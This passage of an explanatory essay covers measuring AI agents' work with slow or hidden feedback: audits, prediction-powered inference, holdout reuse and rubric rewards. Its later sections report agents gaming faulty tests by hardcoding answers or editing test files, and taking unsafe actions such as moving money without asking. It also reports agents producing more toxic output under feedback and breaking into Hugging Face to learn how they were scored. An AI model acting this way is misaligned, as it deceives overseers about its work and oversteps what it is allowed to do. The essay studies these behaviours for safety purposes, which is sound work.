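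The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients. But people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients. At the score that placed patients in the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing the gap in health between patients with equal scores would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

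The researchers discovered this bias by looking at diagnoses and test results that the hospital already held. A developer who checked predictions against bills would have found no problem, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed it. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers trained a version to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Recorded diagnoses are also imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded, so the measured gap may be too small.

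### When people learn from experience

If feedback limits what agents can learn, people with poor feedback should fail to become experts, however long they work. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein admired the intuition of experienced firefighters and nurses, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn those clues.

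Chess players have both reliable clues and feedback on their decisions. People who pick individual shares or predict politics decades ahead usually have only clues that barely predict the result. A radiologist may have reliable clues in an image but lacks feedback if nobody reports which diagnoses were wrong. An anaesthetist gets far better feedback, because the patient's breathing and blood pressure change within minutes. The same person can therefore be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to expertise, because people can feel equally sure in both parts.

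The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes *kind* learning environments, where experience gives an accurate picture of what works, from *wicked* ones, where it misleads. He describes an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between examinations. Many of the patients he suspected did develop typhoid, probably because he had infected them. He got frequent feedback about the disease itself, but each new case made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

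A weekly sales report can mislead the café's agent in the same way if the agent's own decisions emptied the shelves. Fast feedback therefore isn't enough, and more practice in a wicked environment can make a person or an agent more confident without making them more accurate.

People can also make up for missing feedback by learning from evidence that others collected. Doctors today avoid flecainide for patients like those in the trial because 63 people died. It took a randomised trial with 1,498 patients to reveal the danger, which no individual doctor's experience would have been enough to show. Language models can also learn from such records, so their own lack of feedback matters less where good records exist.

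### Practising on fast tasks for slow ones

An agent might also avoid the problem by practising on tasks where results come quickly. A developer could train it on programming, mathematics and short-term predictions, then give it a problem that takes ten years. If the practice produced general reasoning skill, the agent would not need a reward that takes ten years to arrive. People seem to do something similar. A new employee who hears what a charity is for can start working towards that purpose, even if nobody has found a way to measure it.

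This argument relies on generalisation from short tasks to long ones and from things people can measure to things they cannot, and an agent might manage one without the other. A model that predicts accurately over one, ten and a hundred minutes may well be fairly accurate over a thousand. But suppose an agent was trained with a reward for orders completed over a week, and a shop owner then leaves it in charge for five years. The agent may have learned to serve customers well, or to raise the number of orders by any means. Both would have earned the same reward in training as long as good service was the best way to win orders. Over five years, an agent that pursues only orders has many more ways to get them at the customers' expense, and better long-term planning would help it find them.

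Competition corrects some of these mistakes. A company that chases revenue growth and ignores everything else may go bankrupt and lose its customers to a better-run rival. But bankruptcy is also late feedback, and it comes only if the neglect eventually costs the company money. A hospital can overlook sick patients with low bills for years without losing money.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that the skills would transfer. He argues that agents become good at what they practise, and that most work leaves no usable record of practice. Books and websites describe how to run a company or negotiate, but they rarely contain the full series of decisions and results. Learning from them is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Code is an exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. He adds that simulations cannot make up for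 the missing records where success depends on what customers want, because the simulator's designers don't know that until customers choose.

Reed's essay is an opinion piece against the idea that AI systems isolated in a data centre could soon become superhuman at everything, and he warns readers about its "bombastic claims". His strongest evidence is the gap between software test results and maintainers' verdicts, which shows that a test score can overstate useful skill. Practice on tests may still produce some useful skill, though, and an agent with partial skills could do well in many fields where feedback is slow.

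### What training on checkable tasks has carried over

Some direct evidence comes from models trained only on mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models and found that most that had improved at mathematics improved little in other subjects. In a controlled comparison using the same mathematical problems, reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other subjects, while imitating written solutions often made the model worse at those subjects. But the tests in other subjects were also benchmarks with immediate scores, so the study tests transfer between topics more than transfer to slow or hidden outcomes.

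Developers have also tried to make hard-to-check work checkable by writing a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain. A second model decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is:

(sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for plain language. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but doesn't ask about duration scores 6/8, or 0.75. It still scores 0.75 if it also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, unless the rubric has an item about that.

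In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used written criteria to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which a model grades the answers using rubrics written by doctors. It scored up to about 30 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall score. The result is evidence that training on one set of written criteria helps an agent meet another. It does not show that patients would be healthier, since the arrhythmia drugs would also have scored well on any rubric doctors wrote before the trial.

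Forecasting gives a cleaner test, because real events settle the answers. A developer can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers became public after the model's training data ended. The usual score is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90 per cent has 0.25, the same as always answering 50 per cent.

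*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 such questions. Averaging seven of its predictions gave a Brier score of 0.193, about the same as OpenAI's much larger o1, and its stated probabilities matched real frequencies more closely than o1's did. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller model on questions made from news articles. Its confidence also became more accurate on other benchmarks, which is evidence that calibration learned from resolved questions can carry over to other tasks.

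These questions had clear answers that arrived fairly soon, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence about forecasts of events decades away. A model tested on past questions can also see the answers, for example in an article with the wrong date. Predictions are also easier to score than decisions. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know what would happen with it and without it, but sees only one of those outcomes. A model trained on the records of heart patients from 1985 could have predicted deaths well and still recommended the drugs that caused some of them.

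Agents' recent work in fields with slow feedback suggests that some skills transfer much better than others. Anthropic did not train a special model to run its shop, but the general models used in the second phase, which had better tools and instructions, learned to price goods sensibly. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments unaided, skills that quick feedback can teach. They did badly at choosing convincing data and deciding when to abandon an idea. Practice on the job may not improve these weaker skills quickly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research organisation Epoch in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve.

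## Correcting a cheap measure with a few true outcomes

When true outcomes are slow or expensive to collect, people can often still collect a few. Suppose a company's agents have tried to repair 10,000 faults in online shops, and an automatic checker has passed 9,000 of the repairs. The company picks 200 of the passed repairs at random and pays engineers to test whether each one works. Thirty of them, or 15 per cent, don't. If the same share of all the passed repairs is wrong, 7,650 of them are right. If every rejected repair is also bad, the agents fixed 76.5 per cent of the faults, although the checker passed 90 per cent of the repairs.

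A different sample of 200 would have given a slightly different estimate. The standard error of the 15 per cent is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Passed repairs make up nine-tenths of the tasks, so the margin for the overall success rate is 0.9 × 1.96 × 2.5, or about 4.5 points.

The company can check its assumption about the 1,000 rejected repairs in the same way. If engineers audit 100 of them and find that 20 work, the estimate rises by 2 points to 78.5 per cent. The margin stays at about 4.5 points because rejected repairs are only a tenth of the total.

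The audit corrects the company's estimate but leaves nearly all the faults in place. About 1,350 of the passed repairs are wrong, and the engineers have identified 30 of them.

### Combining many scores with a few audits

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general version of this correction that also works for graded scores:

estimate = average score for all the work − average of (score − true outcome) in the audit

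With n audited pieces of work and N that have only a score, the 95 per cent margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of (score − true outcome) / n + variance of the score / N)

Survey statisticians have long used this estimate for averages and call it the *difference estimator*. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to medians and other quantities.

Suppose a model scores 10,000 research summaries from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.90. Experts grade a random 200 of them, and the model's scores for those summaries are on average 0.14 higher than the experts' grades. Subtracting 0.14 from 0.90 gives a corrected estimate of 0.76. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the differences and 0.3 for the model's scores, the margin of error is about 0.03. If the experts' grades have a standard deviation of 0.4, getting the same margin without the model would take nearly four times as many grades.

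A judge that always scores 0.14 too high is as useful here as an unbiased one, because the correction removes any constant error. Its usefulness depends on how much its errors vary. If they vary more than the outcomes do, the interval is wider with the scores than with the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the data to choose a weight for the scores, so that a useless judge has almost no influence.

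A pass-or-fail checker may add less precision than you would expect from its 10,000 verdicts. If the company had drawn its 200 audits from all the repairs, the audits alone would have given a margin of error of 5.9 points, and adding the checker's verdicts would have reduced it to 4.8. About 100 more audits would have reduced it by the same amount without the checker.

### Drawing the sample

These margins hold only if the audited work is typical of the rest. If the engineers had inspected only repairs that customers complained about, they might have found 60 per cent of them wrong and put the success rate at 36 per cent. Inspecting more of those repairs would narrow the margin without correcting the bias.

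The company should also draw the sample after the agents finish. Suppose the agents can tell in advance which 200 repairs the engineers will inspect, and get all of them right by spending extra time on them. The audit then puts the success rate at 90 per cent, even though the other repairs fail as often as before. This can happen without anyone intending it. If training rewards only the audited tasks, and something in the task description identifies them, training will favour agents that work harder on those tasks.

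The checker must also stay fixed. If developers adjust it until it agrees with the 200 audits, its errors will be smaller on those repairs than elsewhere. The proof in *Prediction-Powered Inference* therefore requires a scoring rule that does not depend on the audited data.

Late outcomes also add uncertainty. Suppose that after a month 30 of the 200 repairs have failed, 150 have worked, and the bank has not yet confirmed the payments for the other 20. Leaving out those 20 assumes that they fail at the same rate as the rest. Without that assumption, the sample's failure rate could be anywhere from 15 to 25 per cent, which puts the overall success rate between 67.5 and 76.5 per cent before allowing for sampling error. Auditing more repairs might not narrow this range, but it would narrow as the bank confirmed more payments.

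### How much to audit

If the company only wants to measure its success rate, the number of audits matters far more than the share of the work it audits. With 200 audits, it can estimate the rate about as precisely for a million repairs as for 10,000. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many audits.

If the company wants to catch failures and fix them, it should compare the cost of a check, c, with the average loss the check prevents. If checking always reveals a fault in time, that loss is wL, where w is the chance that a passed repair is wrong and L is the cost of an undetected failure. A check is worthwhile when wL is greater than c. With w at 15 per cent and c at £5, a failure must cost more than about £33 to justify a check. The company should therefore check every passed repair if a failure costs £100, but if it costs £20, catching failures is not enough to justify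 checking. When some repairs are riskier than others, the company should check those whose chance of being wrong exceeds c/L.

A low random audit rate makes more sense for reliable work that may suddenly go wrong, for example because a payment company changes its rules. If the company audits a share q of the work, about 1/q failures occur on average before an audit finds one, however common the failures are. Let b be the chance per task that such a fault begins. The cost per task is then roughly:

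cq + bL/q

This is lowest when q = √(bL/c). With a £5 check, a £100 failure and one new fault per 10,000 tasks, the best checking rate is about 4.5 per cent. If failures cost four times as much, that rate only doubles. The calculation assumes that failures are otherwise rare and that finding one is enough to stop the rest. Where 15 per cent of repairs already fail, one more failure would not reveal a new fault, and the company would have to watch for a rise in the failure rate.

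Audits can also discourage shortcuts in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for fooling the checker and 0 for admitting failure, but loses P instead if an audit catches it, which happens with probability q. The average reward for fooling the checker is then (1 − q) − qP, which is negative when q is above 1/(1 + P). With a penalty of 19, auditing just over 5 per cent of the work is enough if audits always catch the shortcut. But honest mistakes that pass the checker would incur the same penalty when audited, so training might also teach the agent to give up on difficult tasks.

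### Why an audit wears out

People usually audit work so they can act on what they find. An agent or its developer sees a result, changes something and tries again. If they keep using the same audited cases, the work may come to fit those cases without improving in general.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly this can go in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores entries against hidden answers. An entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the final entry would score about 61 per cent on the leaderboard. It would score 50 per cent on new questions, because the entrant has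 learned nothing about the subject.

Ordinary careful work can have the same result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 measurements of each case. The labels were random, so no method could predict them correctly more than 50 per cent of the time. The analyst kept only measurements that correlated with the labels in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution. A predictor combining 500 of these measurements labelled over 63 per cent of the held-out cases correctly.

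The damage depends on whether earlier results influence later work. With 10,000 held-out cases, a single candidate's score will be within 1.4 points of its true value with 95 per cent probability. If someone fixes 1,000 candidates before seeing any scores, all of them will be within 2.3 points with the same probability, or within 3.0 points for a million candidates. These bounds are not guaranteed when an agent writes each candidate after reading the previous scores.

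Every extra bit of audit results an agent receives can double the risk that its next piece of work does misleadingly well on the audited cases. An agent that has received r bits could have received up to 2^r different messages, so its next piece of work is one of up to 2^r possibilities. Each has a small chance of doing misleadingly well, and the chance that at least one does can be 2^r times as large. An audit that returns only pass or fail, like the hidden one in the Atari experiment, reveals at most one bit each time.

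Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the *Ladder*, that reveals less by publishing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, an entrant's published score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries they submit.

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst already knew. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with some random noise. It stops returning results after it has given a fixed number of these noisy ones.

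| Use of n held-out cases for k results | What stays accurate | Size of the error, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Score k candidates fixed in advance | Every score | √(log k / n) |
| Return every score and let later work respond | Nothing, once k is close to n | Up to √(k/n) |
| Ladder | The best score so far, for any number of entries | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) |
| Reusable holdout | Every answer until the budget runs out | √(log k / n), times a factor that grows with the budget |

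The reusable holdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, provided that fewer than about n² of them reveal overfitting. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions that each depend on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method that comes close to this limit. The Ladder avoids the limit by not giving every entry an accurate score.

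These guarantees are weak for realistic amounts of data. With 10,000 held-out cases, the Ladder's proof limits the error only to about 16 points after 1,000 entries and 19 after a million. The reusable holdout's proof requires about 70 million cases to guarantee answers to 1,000 questions within 5 points, with a budget of ten. Both methods did much better in experiments. The Ladder's scores had little bias under an attack like the one with random answers. The reusable holdout prevented the false 63 per cent, though with looser settings than its proof allows.

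An audit may also become unreliable more slowly under ordinary use than under attack. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 entries to a real competition with 200 teams. The rankings were almost the same as the ordinary leaderboard's, because little overfitting had occurred. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who look only for clear improvements on their best score already behave much like the Ladder.

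An agent that runs as many copies could be harder to contain. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Copies that share their audit results would have much the same effect as those accounts.

The simplest protection is to draw a new sample for each audit, which the repair company can do because new work keeps arriving. But new samples only prevent an agent from fitting particular cases. If the engineers never look for security holes, an agent can learn to leave them in, even if every audit uses different repairs.

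### Letting agents report a faulty test

An agent often discovers a fault in a checker before the checker's owner does. The agent can then exploit the fault or report it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether agents cheat less when they have a tool for reporting faults.

Eight recent models each attempted nine programming problems with known faults in their tests, such as a checker that rejected valid answers. Each model tried each problem five times under every condition, giving 360 runs per condition. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent wrote expected answers directly into its program or edited the test files, even if its program was correct.

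| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy that banned specific forms of cheating | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

Each measure reduced hacking overall, and combining the policy with the tool worked best for every model. With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and the two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. One of the Gemini models hacked more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. The combination had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved.

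The agents had often noticed the faults without reporting them. They raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44 per cent of all 1,800 runs, but did so in their final answers in only 12 per cent. Of the 154 reports that agents did file, 153 identified the real fault.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having a tool, because agents given the tool were also told that reporting was better than gaming the tests. The 23.6 per cent cheating rate isn't typical, because Gomez chose problems with faulty tests and left out six models that rarely cheated on them. The experiment used only nine problems, all from programming competitions, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

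Reports cannot replace a random audit. Every problem in the experiment was faulty, but agents with the tool filed a report in only 21 per cent of runs. Using the reports to estimate the share of faulty problems would have given a figure about five times too low.

### When more feedback does harm

Giving an agent more feedback can help it achieve more, but Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) found in *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that it can also make the agent do more harm. In *in-context reward hacking*, an agent responds to live feedback in ways that improve its score on the measured goal but also increase harmful side effects, with no change to its weights. They describe two mechanisms.

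In *output refinement*, the agent repeatedly revises its output. The researchers had GPT-4 write tweets for news organisations and try to make them more engaging in each round. The tweets became more engaging, but also more toxic. A simple correlation can produce this effect even though nobody asked for offensive tweets. Suppose engagement and toxicity have a correlation of 0.3 among the possible tweets. If each round raises engagement by one standard deviation, toxicity rises by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the relationship holds, ten rounds raise toxicity by about three standard deviations.

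In *policy refinement*, the agent changes its plan. For example, an agent trying to pay a bill from a nearly empty account might get an error and respond by moving money from another account without asking. In a simulated set of software tools, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used error messages to recover from failures, but they also took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors.

Pan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), reports that toxicity still rose when the instructions told GPT-4 to avoid it. Using a larger model did not help either, as the problem was worse in the larger Claude 3 models. Competition between four agents also raised engagement and toxicity. All these models are now old and the experiments were simulations, so the results show how the mechanisms work but not how often current agents cause such harm.

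*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models are still vulnerable, at least to misleading feedback. In its experiments, models were given wrong test results while writing programs. In one example, a model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests. After seeing a failure from a wrong test, the model changed the program to satisfy that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Like the robot arm with the knocked camera on a short move, the model would have done better with no feedback. Both open and proprietary models sometimes gave up correct programs in this way. The feedback here damaged the work itself, whereas the tweets had side effects on other people. Training two small models on examples with wrong test results made them more resistant.

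In Gomez's baseline, recent models cheated in nearly a quarter of runs when faulty tests blocked them. But she did not compare them with agents that saw no test results, so we can't tell from her experiment how much of the cheating was due to the feedback.

Newer methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model think through possible safety constraints before acting, then generated and combined several candidate actions to find one that met them. This cut the growth in GPT-4's toxicity on the tweet task by 39 per cent. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which studies models that exploit loopholes in wider social systems, found that self-criticism and model-written patches often closed only the shallow loopholes. The loopholes a model finds can still show people which rules need fixing, much as a report of a faulty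 test does.

Agents may also look for information about their scoring that they were not meant to have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to do this mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Developers can look for harmful feedback loops before they release an agent. Pan and colleagues recommend testing it over more rounds of feedback, with several kinds of feedback loop and with unusual events such as unexpected errors. A test that stopped after one tweet would have missed most of the rise in toxicity, and a test in which every payment succeeded would not have shown what the agent does when the account is empty.
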